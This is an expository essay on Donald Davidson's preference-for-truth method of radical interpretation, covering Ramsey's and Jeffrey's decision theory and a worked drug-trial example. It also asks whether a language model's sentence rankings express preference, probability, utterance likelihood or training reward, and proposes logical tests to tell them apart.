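# Davidson's preference-for-truth method applied to language models' sentence rankings

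## The problem of recovering meaning, belief and desire together

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) asked what it would take to understand a speaker with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what the speaker thinks or wants, a task he called radical interpretation. From 1978 onwards he argued that an interpreter could in principle do this by starting from one attitude, the speaker's preference that one sentence be true rather than another. Given enough of these preferences, and a view of the events that cause them, the interpreter could work out what the sentences mean, how firmly the speaker believes each one, and how much the speaker wants each to be true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, will rank sentences when prompted, which makes them inviting subjects for the method.

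Davidson came to the idea through decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, which occupied much of his early career, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson* describes two other influences, Alfred Tarski and W. V. O. Quine. Tarski, a logician, had shown how a finite set of rules can state the conditions under which each of infinitely many sentences is true. Quine, a philosopher, spent 1958–59 at Stanford finishing *Word and Object*, which Davidson read in manuscript. Most of what follows comes from Davidson's posthumous essay collection, *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

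### One observation, several unknowns

A learner of English looks at a bull and says "That's a cow". She may have mistaken the animal, or she may consistently use "cow" for cattle of either sex. Davidson points out that her behaviour towards this one sentence cannot show which. A speaker holds a sentence true because of both what she takes it to mean and what she believes. An interpreter who knew either one could infer the other, but at the start he knows neither. Further sentences help: if she assents to "That's an udder" in front of cows and usually not in front of bulls, the interpreter can compare this with her use of "cow". But each further sentence also involves a meaning and a belief that he has to work out.

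Choices raise the same difficulty with belief and desire. In an example of Davidson's, a climber wants to see into the next valley. Mountain K1 is the easier climb but may give no view, while K2 is harder but certain to give one. She values climbing K1 with a view at 1, climbing K1 without one at 0, and climbing K2 at some number v in between. If she weighs values by probabilities, she will climb K1 if she thinks the probability of a view from it is greater than v. Someone who watches her set off up K1 therefore learns only that this probability is greater than v, and doesn't learn either number. She may be confident of the view (0.9) and hardly mind the harder mountain (v = 0.8), or she may doubt that she will see anything (0.4) and dread the harder mountain (v = 0.3).

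Quine had worked on recovering meaning and belief together. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, who records which sentences they assent to or dissent from, and in what circumstances. As Rabinowicz explains in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, the linguist can defend almost any guess about what a sentence means by changing his guess about what the speaker believes. Quine's remedy was to hold belief roughly steady. The linguist supposes that the speakers mostly believe what he would believe in their place, so if they accept a sentence when it rains and reject it when it does not, he takes it to mean that it is raining. Philosophers call this supposition the principle of charity. Quine held that even with this principle, several incompatible translations would fit all the evidence, a conclusion that appears in Rabinowicz and Österberg's *Donald Davidson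 i Uppsala* (1980), a Swedish report on a lecture series that Davidson gave that year. Davidson accepted this, and where a change in the meanings offsets a change in the beliefs, he thought the choice between translations no more troubling than the choice between grams and ounces.

Davidson was stricter than Quine about charity. Rabinowicz notes that Quine allowed the linguist to drop the assumption of agreement where this made the translation strikingly simpler. Davidson thought an interpreter who dropped it entirely would have no reason to credit the speaker with beliefs at all. Lepore and Ludwig distinguish two demands within his principle. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely rational. Correspondence requires the interpreter to take the speaker as responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would respond to in similar circumstances. Neither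 demand rules out error or disagreement. Davidson wanted agreement on general regularities more than on particular cases, and on what anyone can see more than on what people have to infer.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had meanwhile solved the problem of belief and desire with bets. His method begins with an event E whose occurrence the person does not care about in itself, such as the fall of a coin, and two prizes A and B, of which she prefers A. She considers two bets: "A if E happens, B if not" and "B if E happens, A if not". Suppose she is indifferent between them. Writing P(E) for her probability and V for the value she sets on a prize, and assuming that she values a bet by its probability-weighted average, we have

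P(E)·V(A) + (1 − P(E))·V(B) = P(E)·V(B) + (1 − P(E))·V(A),

which simplifies to (2P(E) − 1)·(V(A) − V(B)) = 0. The two prizes differ in value, so P(E) must be ½. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* set out the conditions for this step. What makes it so useful is that a bare indifference has yielded an exact probability, although nobody knew beforehand how much better A was than B.

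Ramsey could use even bets to build a scale of value. If a person finds a prize exactly as good as an even bet on A and B, the prize lies halfway between them in value, and repeating this step fills in the rest of the scale. The scale can then be used to measure her other beliefs. Suppose A is worth 100 and B is worth 0, and she is indifferent between a sure prize worth 30 and the bet "A if it snows tomorrow, B if not". Her probability of snow is then 0.3. This method works only if her preferences are consistent. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of numbers will describe her preferences. Davidson regarded such requirements as part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, not as convenient assumptions that a better experiment might drop.

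### Why neither method can come first

An obvious plan is to run one method and feed its results into the other. Davidson thought that the plan fails in both directions.

Ramsey's method requires the experimenter to describe bets in words, such as "you win a horse if the coin comes up heads." The experimenter assumes that the subject understands those words as he does, an assumption that, according to Davidson, experimental results had repeatedly challenged. An interpreter who does not yet know the language is in a worse position, because he cannot tell that a sentence connects an event to a prize, as a bet does, until he has already interpreted much of what the speaker says.

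An interpreter could start, as Quine does, from a speaker's assent and dissent. These may be enough to interpret "It is raining", but the meaning of a more theoretical sentence depends largely on what the speaker counts as evidence for it. In Davidson's example, a rise in the probability she gives to "There is a patter on the roof" should raise the probability she gives to "It is raining". To trace this relation, the interpreter needs her degrees of belief, which he can neither observe directly nor get from a yes or a no. Ramsey had to construct them from preferences. Assent also has no direct connection with action, so an interpreter who takes a speaker's "yes" as sincere is already assuming something about her purposes.

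Decision theory and the theory of meaning each depend on the other, and the interpreter starts with neither. Davidson concluded that the interpreter must solve for meaning, belief and desire together, using observations that presuppose none of them.

### Preferring true

Davidson settled on observing which of two sentences an agent would rather have true, an attitude called preferring true. An interpreter can observe this without knowing what either sentence means. Richard Jeffrey, an American decision theorist, had already removed bets from the foundations of decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where people's preferences range over propositions, or what sentences say. Davidson replaced the propositions with the sentences themselves, which the speaker understands but the interpreter at first does not.

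A single preference of this sort reveals very little. Say the interpreter has numbered a woman's sentences and finds that she would rather have number 14 true than number 22. Perhaps 14 means that a letter arrives today and 22 that none does, and she expects the letter to contain money, which she wants. Perhaps the meanings are the other way round and she expects a bill. Many other combinations of meaning, belief and desire would explain the same preference, so the interpreter has to look for a pattern across many preferences. Ramsey had shown that rational preferences among bets have enough structure to separate belief from desire. Davidson hoped that preferences among sentences, with more structure imposed on them, would separate meaning as well.

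Davidson starts from preferences about which sentences are true largely because reports of these preferences are extensional, meaning that they stay true when one replaces a description of something with another description of the same thing. A report that someone prefers sentence 14 true to sentence 22 relates a person and two sentences, so it stays true if one calls sentence 14 "the sentence on the blue card" or calls the person "the tenant upstairs". Reports of belief and desire, however, are sensitive to how one words their content. The true report that Galileo believed that the earth moves may become false if one replaces "the earth" with "the third planet from the sun", since Galileo might not have thought of the earth under that description.

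The interpreter's data must not contain what he is trying to find out. If he recorded that the speaker wants *a letter to arrive*, he would already have identified one of her desires, and for that he would need to know what her words mean. But he can record that she prefers one sentence to be true rather than another before he understands anything she says. This preference is still a fact about her mind, and Davidson did not claim to have reduced the mental to the physical. In a 1990 passage that Rabinowicz quotes, he wanted to avoid only data that name the content of a mental state, not all data about mental states.

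Extensionality alone does not single out preferring true, since holding true is also a relation between a person and a sentence. Rabinowicz finds it unclear why Davidson did without evidence of which sentences a person holds true. He guesses that Davidson may have wanted elegance, or suspected that flat yes-or-no belief is hard to ascribe to anyone. Davidson had good reasons for wanting more evidence than assent, but they do not justify discarding assent. He also said little about how an interpreter would detect a preference between sentences the interpreter does not understand. His answer was that a wrong test would be exposed because it would yield nothing intelligible. Confidence in the test then depends heavily on the final result, and even more so when the subject is a machine and nobody has agreed beforehand that there are preferences to detect.

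### The "official story"

Davidson gave the name "official story" to his outline of how the interpretation would go. With the preferences collected, it has five steps.

1. The interpreter finds the speaker's words for "not", "and", "or" and the like, by looking for an expression that enters into her preferences as "not both" would have to. Logicians call this connective the Sheffer stroke.
2. Using those words, he calculates how probable she takes each sentence to be. The calculation depends on Jeffrey's desirability axiom, which makes the value of an "or" sentence with incompatible parts a probability-weighted average of the values of the parts.
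3. He calculates how desirable the truth of each sentence is to her.
4. He watches which events move the probabilities of her simplest sentences. If one of them becomes highly probable when the coffee is ready, and improbable when it is not, he tentatively takes it to mean that the coffee is ready.
5. He interprets the remaining sentences by what she counts as evidence for them, and works towards a truth theory, a finite set of rules that gives the truth conditions of everything she can say.

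The interpreter then doesn't have to work out the speaker's beliefs and desires separately. Once he knows what a sentence means and that she gives it a probability of 0.9, he knows what she believes and how firmly.

Davidson had the most trouble identifying the logical words, and his approach changed from one version to the next. He first presented the project in a lecture at Kirchberg, Austria, in 1978. In the paper he published in 1980, he looked for "neither-nor", which, Rabinowicz explains, does not work as it stands. In later papers, which continued until 1996, he looked for "not both" instead. The essay in *Problems of Rationality* is dated 1980 but contains the later step, with thanks to the Swedish logician Stig Kanger, so it is not a reliable guide to what Davidson published that year. Accounts of the change also differ slightly. According to Rabinowicz's later history, Davidson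 presented the new idea in Uppsala in the spring of 1980, but Rabinowicz and Österberg, writing that same year, reported that he had not yet found a method.

Davidson meant the five steps to show which features of thought and language allow one person to interpret another at all, not to describe what people do. If there is a way to get from preferences to meanings, the structure it relies on may be part of what makes thought intelligible to others. He granted that real interpreters never have enough evidence about preferences, always have plenty of other evidence, and make endless assumptions about what the people they meet want and are likely to mean. Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky objected that neither linguists studying a new language nor children learning their first one proceed this way. Davidson replied that they had mistaken his question about how interpretation is possible for one about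 how people actually do it.

The reply is fair, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to carry out the steps. Davidson could assume any number of consistent preferences, whereas an experimenter has a finite list of sentences and answers that sometimes conflict. Davidson admitted that his formal theory does not allow for inconsistency, so the interpreter must use charity to accommodate it when fitting the theory to an actual person.

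### Why language models look like suitable subjects

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is to follow a given text. Engineers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the program predicts well across an enormous body of writing. It then produces text by predicting one piece after another. A base model has had only this training. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. To make a chat model, developers train a base model further, commonly on sample conversations and judgments about which of its replies are better, until it answers as an assistant with a fairly steady manner. Either kind can produce a ranking of sentences, but it is much less obvious whose ranking a base model's would be.

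Davidson's method requires many comparisons between sentences, which are easier to collect from a language model than from a person. A list of 1,000 sentences contains 499,500 pairs. A person would tire, and would remember earlier answers and try to be consistent with them. A program can put every pair to a model in both orders and in slightly different wordings, each time in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others. A model also takes in and produces sentences, so the experimenter need not infer attitudes towards sentences from gestures or purchases. The method suits models less well at its fourth step, where the interpreter has to see which events in a shared world change the speaker's probabilities. Davidson discussed machines in an essay on Alan Turing's test of whether a person can tell a computer from a human being by its answers to questions. He argued that such answers can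 give evidence that a machine has the syntax of a language right, but cannot show that it means anything by its words, because the questioner never observes what in the world those words are responses to.

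## How probabilities are calculated from a preference ranking

Once the interpreter has found the speaker's words for "not", "and" and "or", he can calculate her probabilities and desirabilities. For this step Davidson relied on Jeffrey's account of preference. In a passage quoted in Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024), a person ranks p above q if she would welcome the news that p is true more than the news that q is true. How much she welcomes a piece of news depends partly on what she expects to come with it, so her ranking contains information about her beliefs.

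### The desirability axiom

Most sentences can be true in more than one way. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the example "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and if she does, she may or may not drown. Suppose the swim has a desirability of 10 for her without cramp and −30 with cramp, and she expects cramp on one swim in twenty. The desirability of the swim is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−30) = 8.

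The desirability axiom is the general rule. For sentences s and t that she is sure are not both true, and provided she gives "s or t" some probability,

des(s or t) = (P(s)·des(s) + P(t)·des(t)) / (P(s) + P(t)).

Dividing by P(s) + P(t) turns the two probabilities into shares that add up to 1 and depend only on the ratio between the probabilities. If she thinks s is three times as probable as t, then s gets three quarters of the weight in the average, whether the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.03 and 0.01.

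Jeffrey's theory uses this axiom where Ramsey's uses bets. Davidson illustrates it with the sentence "The agent bets one dollar", where the agent believes that she will win five dollars if the next card is a club and nothing if it is not. The desirability of the sentence is the average of the desirabilities of two cases, betting when the next card is a club and betting when it is not, weighted by how probable she thinks each case is if she bets. Unlike Ramsey's method, Jeffrey's allows her to like or dislike clubs, and even to think that she has some chance of winning the five dollars when the card is a heart.

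### Solving for probability

Now let t be the negation of s. The sentence "s or not-s" is a tautology, T, and the two probabilities add up to 1, so the axiom becomes

des(T) = P(s)·des(s) + (1 − P(s))·des(not-s).

Solving for P(s) gives

P(s) = (des(T) − des(not-s)) / (des(s) − des(not-s)).

One can picture this as a line with not-s at one end, s at the other and T between them. P(s) is the distance from not-s to T as a fraction of the line's length. Learning that T is true tells her nothing new, so T marks how good she expects things to be before she learns anything. If she is almost sure that a cheque is in the post, T lies close to s, because the cheque's arrival would hardly improve on what she expected, and if she is almost sure that it is not, T lies close to not-s.

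Davidson follows Jeffrey in setting the desirability of a tautology, des(T), at 0, since nobody cares whether a tautology is true. Jeffrey calls a sentence good if it ranks above T and bad if it ranks below. With T at 0, the formula gives the odds of s: P(s)/P(not-s) = −des(not-s)/des(s). For example, if s is good with a desirability of 3 and not-s is bad with a desirability of −1, the agent considers s one third as probable as not-s.

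It follows that s and not-s cannot both be good or both be bad, because two positive or two negative numbers never average to 0. If an interpreter gave s a desirability of 6 and not-s a desirability of 2, the formula would yield a probability of −0.5 for s. If the speaker prefers s to T, she must not also prefer not-s to T. The interpreter can check this from the ranking alone, without assigning numbers.

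Expectant parents who say they would be delighted with a boy and delighted with a girl do not break the rule, because they are comparing each with having no baby. If they are certain that they will have a baby and that it will be a boy or a girl, T amounts to "a boy or a girl", and they cannot consistently rank both outcomes above T.

The formula does not work for sentences the speaker is indifferent to. If s ranks level with T, then so does not-s, and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. She may still have firm beliefs about such a sentence, for example that the number of pages in a book she will never read is even. Jeffrey spends much of a chapter of *The Logic of Decision* on measuring the probabilities of indifferent propositions. One way, based on the desirability axiom, is to join the indifferent sentence to an incompatible one that she does care about. Suppose g has a probability of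 0.25 and a desirability of 6, while n is indifferent. If "g or n" has a desirability of 3, half that of g, then n must be as probable as g, so its probability is also 0.25.

### A drug trial

In this example, a speaker is sure that exactly one of three sentences about a drug trial is true: A, "it is delayed"; B, "it succeeds"; and C, "it fails". She wants the trial to succeed and thinks a delay would be exactly as bad as a failure. The table lists these sentences and their combinations in the order she ranks them, with the last three tied.

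| Sentence | P | des |
|---|---|---|
| B ("it succeeds") | 0.25 | 6 |
| A or B | 0.55 | 1.64 |
| C or B | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| T | 1 | 0 |
| A ("it is delayed") | 0.30 | −2 |
| C ("it fails") | 0.45 | −2 |
| A or C | 0.75 | −2 |

The three basic sentences cover every possibility, so their weighted average should equal the desirability of T, and it does:

0.30 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 + 0.45 × (−2) = −0.6 + 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.

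To recover the probability of success, the interpreter needs the desirability of its negation. "Not-B" is equivalent to "A or C", which has a desirability of −2 because both its parts do. So

P(B) = (0 − (−2)) / (6 − (−2)) = 2/8 = 0.25.

The same method gives C a probability of about 0.45. Its negation is "A or B", so the calculation is (0 − 1.64) / (−2 − 1.64). Each sentence also lies on the opposite side of T from its negation, as the rule requires. The table omits contradictions such as "A and not-A" because their probability is 0, and calculating their desirability from the axiom would require dividing by 0.

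### What order alone reveals

These calculations began with the numbers 6 and −2, which the interpreter does not have. He has only the order of the sentences.

Her ranking shows that she considers A less probable than C. She ranks A and C level, but she ranks "A or B" above "C or B". Both combinations join the same good sentence, B, to an equally bad one, so the difference must come from how probable she thinks A and C are. If she learned that "A or B" was true, she would give success a probability of 0.25/0.55, or about 45 per cent. If she learned that "C or B" was true, she would give it 0.25/0.70, or about 36 per cent. Success is more probable in the first case because A is less probable than C. The interpreter can draw this conclusion without knowing how much she wants the trial to succeed or what any of the sentences mean.

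Broome uses this comparison to test whether two sentences are equally probable. The test starts with two incompatible sentences that rank level and joins each, with "or", to a third sentence that is incompatible with both and ranks higher or lower than they do. The two combinations rank level exactly when the original sentences are equally probable. Davidson uses negations instead. When two sentences rank level, the one whose negation ranks higher is less probable if the sentences are good and more probable if they are bad. In the drug trial, both tests use the same observation, because "A or B" is the negation of C and "C or B" is the negation of A.

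These comparisons can also produce ratios if the speaker has enough sentences. Suppose she regards a coin as fair and irrelevant to the trial. Four tosses have sixteen possible sequences, so they divide "it fails" into sixteen more specific sentences, such as "it fails and the coin lands heads every time". All sixteen rank level with one another and with A, and the test shows that the sixteen are equally probable. The interpreter can then compare combinations of them with A. He will find that A is more probable than ten of them together and less probable than eleven, so P(A) lies between 10/16 and 11/16 of P(C). The true ratio is two thirds, and more tosses would bring him closer to it.

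Davidson thought that such comparisons, with suitable assumptions about which sentences exist, were enough to establish a scale of probability, after which the desirabilities would be easy to find. Ramsey found desirabilities first and then probabilities, as Bradley notes in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. Other numbers would fit the ranking as well as the interpreter's final ones, but A is less probable than C in every set that fits.

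### The conditions on a ranking

The argument so far assumes that the speaker's ranking follows the desirability axiom. The interpreter cannot observe probabilities or desirabilities, so he needs conditions stated in terms of the ranking itself. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied them in 1966 and 1967. His representation theorem shows that if a ranking of propositions meets four conditions, there is a probability function and a desirability function such that one proposition ranks above another exactly when it has the greater desirability. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions as ordering, averaging, impartiality and continuity. The theorem also assumes more propositions than any language has sentences to express.

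Ordering requires that the speaker can compare any two sentences, either preferring one or ranking them equally, and that her comparisons are consistent. If she prefers s to t and t to u, she must prefer s to u. Ties must carry over in the same way. Rabinowicz points out that this may fail when people compare things in several respects at once, and that they may refuse to rank very different things. Faulty ties would be a particular problem here, because the test of equal probability starts from a tie.

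Averaging requires that "s or t", for incompatible s and t, rank between the two, or level with both if they are level. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. She should rank visiting one or the other below a sure visit to her favourite and above a sure visit to the Getty. The condition seems hard to object to, since a sentence can hardly be better news than every way in which it could be true. But it cannot hold for sentences that she is certain are false. If t is such a sentence, "s or t" would rank level with s, when averaging requires it to rank between s and t unless they are level. Broome notes that Bolker's answer is to leave such sentences out of the ranking, so an interpreter would have to discover which ones they are.

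Impartiality requires the test of equal probability to give the same result whichever third sentence the interpreter uses. Suppose a fourth possible outcome, D, is that the company running the trial is sold. If "A or B" ranked equal to "C or B", the interpreter would conclude that delay and failure were equally probable. If "A or D" then ranked above "C or D", he would conclude that they were not, and no single set of probabilities could fit both rankings.

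This condition is harder to justify than averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* quotes Jeffrey's admission that "the axiom is there because we need it". The entry also offers the defence that if two equally ranked sentences differed in probability, a reasonable person would prefer the combination that gave her the better chance of the good outcome, whatever that outcome was. But this assumes that she already weighs outcomes by their chances, which the theorem is meant to establish. Broome makes the same objection to the usual explanation of the condition, and adds that the main rival theory, Leonard Savage's, relies on an axiom with the same weakness.

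Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. The sentences "it succeeds within one year", "it succeeds within two years" and so on come ever closer to "it succeeds eventually". If someone prefers "it succeeds eventually" to some other sentence, then for every large enough number n, they must also prefer "it succeeds within n years" to that other sentence. An experimenter cannot test this condition on a finite list, because only an infinite series of sentences could violate it.

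Davidson needs one more condition because he ranks sentences, whereas Jeffrey ranks propositions. "A or B" and "It is not the case that neither A nor B" express the same proposition, so they are one item in Jeffrey's ranking but two in Davidson's. As Rabinowicz notes, Davidson must therefore require that sentences rank equally if their "not"s, "and"s and "or"s make them equivalent. This is easy to satisfy for short sentences, but almost anyone would fail to satisfy it for long sentences with enough negations.

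### Why one kind of object

Savage's theory, published in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), uses states, which are ways the world might be, outcomes, which are what the agent might end up with, and acts, which assign an outcome to every state. The agent ranks acts, and the theorist derives probabilities for states and utilities for outcomes from that ranking. For example, if she would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, she thinks rain is more probable. Ramsey's bets are like acts with only two outcomes each. Jeffrey's theory uses only propositions. "It rains", "I take an umbrella" and "I stay dry" all belong to a single ranking, and each has both a probability and a desirability.

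To obtain enough preferences for his theorem, Savage has the agent rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to mention the weather: "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". The agent must then also rank an act that produces this outcome if the weather is cold. More generally, a gamble attaches an outcome to an event that may be unable to cause it, as when a coin toss is supposed to settle tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory never requires anyone to rank such acts. It combines sentences with "or", and as Broome emphasises, each part keeps the probability that the agent already gives it.

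A more basic difficulty with Savage's theory is that an interpreter would have to sort the speaker's sentences into those about states, outcomes and acts before using it, and he does not yet know what any of them are about. He would also have to choose states whose probabilities do not depend on what the speaker does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a smoker is deciding whether to quit. An obvious way to divide up the states is by how long she will live, but she probably believes that quitting would affect this. The interpreter would need to know this about her beliefs before he could measure them. Ramsey's bets are no easier to recognise in an unknown language. Davidson adds that an experimenter can pick events that suit the theory, whereas a general method of interpretation "cannot be so choosy".

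Elliott points out that a list from best to worst gives only the rank of each item, so a theory that derives more from it needs extra structure. Savage finds that structure inside acts, by comparing those that share outcomes in some states. Jeffrey uses only propositions, which have no inner structure in his theory, so he relies on the logical relations between them. For Davidson this is the decisive advantage, because the interpreter doesn't have to analyze a sentence such as "it succeeds", provided he can tell when a sentence is the negation of another or joins two others with "or". Davidson called the uniformity of using only propositions "essential" to combining decision theory with interpretation.

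Jeffrey's theory treats acts as sentences like any others, which causes a problem when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Broome considers two twins who think alike and must each act nicely or nastily. If both are nice, each receives 5, and if both are nasty, each receives 1. If only one is nasty, she receives 7 and her sister 0. Suppose one twin is 90 per cent sure that her sister will do whatever she does. Then "I act nicely" is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 to her, and "I act nastily" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet whatever her sister does, she gains by being nasty. Most people who consider the case therefore think that a purely self-interested twin should be nasty, which makes Jeffrey's theory look like a poor guide to action.

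Broome replies that the theory still measures value correctly. The twin would be right to be pleased on learning that she was going to act nicely, because her sister would probably do the same. Preferring a sentence true is the same kind of attitude, so Davidson can accept the reply. But his discussion of the dollar bet also speaks of an agent *choosing* to make a sentence true, and the twin's choice may differ from her preference about what is true. For Jeffrey's formula to work, an interpreter must find out which sentence the speaker would rather have true, and cannot assume that her choices reveal it.

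## Whether a model's ranking shows what it wants true or what it is likely to say

An interpreter can get a ranking of sentences from a language model by calculating how likely the model is to produce each one, or by asking it, for every pair, which sentence it would rather have true. The interpreter could put either ranking through Jeffrey's formula, but the formula recovers probabilities only from a ranking by preference. Given any other kind of ranking, the formula produces numbers that don't measure what the model believes.

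### Four things a ranking might express

A model may rank s above t because it would rather have s true, which is what Davidson's method requires. It may also rank s higher because it considers s more probable, or only because it is more likely to produce the words in s. Or training may have led it to favor saying s because the people who judged its replies liked s more than t.

Davidson treats wanting a sentence to be true and believing it as separate attitudes. A person may want "Poverty is eradicated" to be true without believing it, or believe it without caring. Neither attitude has a fixed connection with speech. People say "It is foggy" to inform someone, but also to tease a friend or tell a story. Counting how often they say it would therefore tell us little about whether they believe it, and even less about whether they want it to be true.

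Davidson's example "I am not struck by a meteor before I finish this paragraph" shows the difference between wanting, believing and saying, though he uses it for another purpose. Any writer would give the sentence a probability close to 1, so it ranks near the top of her order of probability. Because she already expects it to be true, its desirability is close to 0, the desirability of a tautology T, so it ranks near T in her order of preference. Hardly anyone ever says it, so it ranks near the bottom of an order of utterance likelihood.

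### How training scores a reply

After a base model has learned to predict text, its developers commonly collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and have people mark the better reply in each pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a second program, a reward model, to these judgments. Then they adjust the language model to produce replies that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the second program, because the language model that best meets this aim already implies a reward for every reply:

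r(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β·log Z(x).

Here x is a prompt and y a reply. The trained model produces y with likelihood π(y | x), and the reference model, the model before this stage of training, produces it with likelihood π_ref(y | x). β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two replies to the same prompt. This leaves, for each reply, β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed its likelihood.

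Reward differs from utterance likelihood even among replies to a single prompt. Suppose training raises one reply's likelihood from 0.01 in the reference model to 0.04, and lowers another's from 0.40 to 0.20. The first reply has the higher reward because it has become four times as likely and the second half as likely, but the trained model is still five times as likely to produce the second. Rafailov and colleagues connect rewards with human judgments through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons in which the chance of picking one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. With β set at 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that judges would pick the first reply eight times out of nine.

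These rewards come from people's preferences between replies, not between states of the world, so they should not be taken as desirabilities. A chat model may get a high reward for telling a bereaved user "I'm sorry that your father died", but this doesn't suggest that it wants fathers to die. A sentence's reward can also vary with the request that precedes it, while its desirability does not. "The trial failed" may get a high reward as an honest answer about a trial that failed, and a low one as the last line of a cheerful story.

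An interpreter also cannot compare rewards across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that if two sets of rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they lead to the same judgments and the same trained model. So there is no fact about whether a good answer to one question has a higher reward than a good answer to another. Even within one prompt, no rule connects the reward for "A or B" with the rewards for A and for B. For example, judges who want a definite answer may rank "it will be delayed or it will succeed" below both "it will be delayed" and "it will succeed."

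### What logic can tell apart

Sentences with "or" distinguish rankings by preference, by probability and by how likely a sentence is to be uttered. Suppose s and t are incompatible sentences and the agent thinks each is possible. In a preference ranking, "s or t" falls between s and t, or level with both if they are level, because its desirability is an average of theirs. In a probability ranking, "s or t" is above both because its probability is P(s) + P(t). No ranking can satisfy both rules. In the drug trial, "it is delayed or it succeeds" ranks between its two parts in desirability and above both in probability.

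Utterance likelihood follows neither rule. To find the likelihood of a string, one multiplies together the likelihoods of its words, each given the words before it. No factor is greater than 1, so extra words can never raise the result. Since "it is delayed or it succeeds" begins with "it is delayed", a model cannot be more likely to produce the whole than to produce its beginning. Probability runs the other way, because whenever "it is delayed" is true the longer sentence is true too. (This holds exactly for bare strings of words. If one counts the full stop, the short sentence is no longer the beginning of the long one, and there may be exceptions.)

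Likelihoods also differ between logically equivalent sentences. A model need not be equally likely to produce "it is delayed or it succeeds" and "it succeeds or it is delayed", and it will be far less likely to produce "it is not the case that it does not succeed" than "it succeeds".

Three sentences from the drug trial show the contrast: B ("it succeeds"), not-B ("it does not succeed") and T ("it succeeds or it does not succeed").

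| What the ranking expresses | Order, from the top |
|---|---|
| Preference | B, T, not-B |
| Probability | T, not-B, B |
| Utterance likelihood | perhaps B, not-B, T |

Suppose B says that a trial will succeed. B has desirability 6 and probability 0.25, not-B has desirability −2 and probability 0.75, and the tautology T has desirability 0 and probability 1. T may well be the least likely of the three to be said, because people seldom utter tautologies and because it is the longest. An experimenter who compared only B with not-B would learn much less, because B is both preferred and more likely to be said. If the speaker had expected the trial to succeed, B would also have been more probably true than not-B.

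### What sentence likelihoods track

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's likelihood depends on how probable it is that someone will want to convey its message, and on whether the sentence conveys that message grammatically. A good model will assign a higher probability to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", because writers more often have reason to mention a man than a Cordelia. The two sentences might still be equally likely to be true, and their truth equally welcome. A message in this sense includes a choice of wording, so "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" count as different messages.

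The researchers tested the account on about 280,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in English and Chinese. The likelihoods of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. When the researchers ignored the pairing, likelihood was poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For example, GPT-2, a small early model, assigned a lower likelihood to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", which is ungrammatical but refers to a single moon, as sentences usually do.

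Other influences on likelihood make a model's ranking still harder to interpret. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) lists naturalness, length and how expected individual words are among the things that raw likelihood mixes with grammar. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes how different ways of writing one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", divide its probability between them. Linguists deal with such influences by comparing sentences that differ in a single respect, but an interpreter can't do this, because a sentence, its negation and a tautology built from them will always differ in length and wording. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) proposes using likelihoods differently, by working out a model's credence in a sentence from how likely the model is to answer yes rather than no when asked whether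 the sentence is true.

### A short battery of tests

An experimenter can use these differences to run four tests on any ranking. In the table, s and t are incompatible, and the model should have no reason to be certain that either is false.

| Test | Preference | Probability | Utterance likelihood | Reward for saying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare s with a logically equivalent sentence | level | level | usually apart | usually apart |
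| Compare "s or t" with s and with t | between them, or level with both | above both | not above the one it begins with | no fixed place |
| Compare T with s and with not-s | between them, or level with both | above both | often below both | no fixed place |
| Change what the user asks for, but none of the facts | order unchanged | order unchanged | order may change | order may change |

A ranking counts as a preference ranking if it meets every condition in the "Preference" column for many different pairs of short sentences s and t.

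Models often answer a repeated question differently, so the conditions need a threshold. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two. A model's choices fit an order under the lenient threshold if it picks the higher item of every pair at least half the time, and under the strict one if it does so at least 90 per cent of the time. For "s or t" to count as lying between s and t by the strict standard, a model that prefers s would have to pick s over "s or t" in at least 90 per cent of trials, and "s or t" over t just as often. Ties are harder to establish, since a model that answers at random also picks each sentence about half the time.

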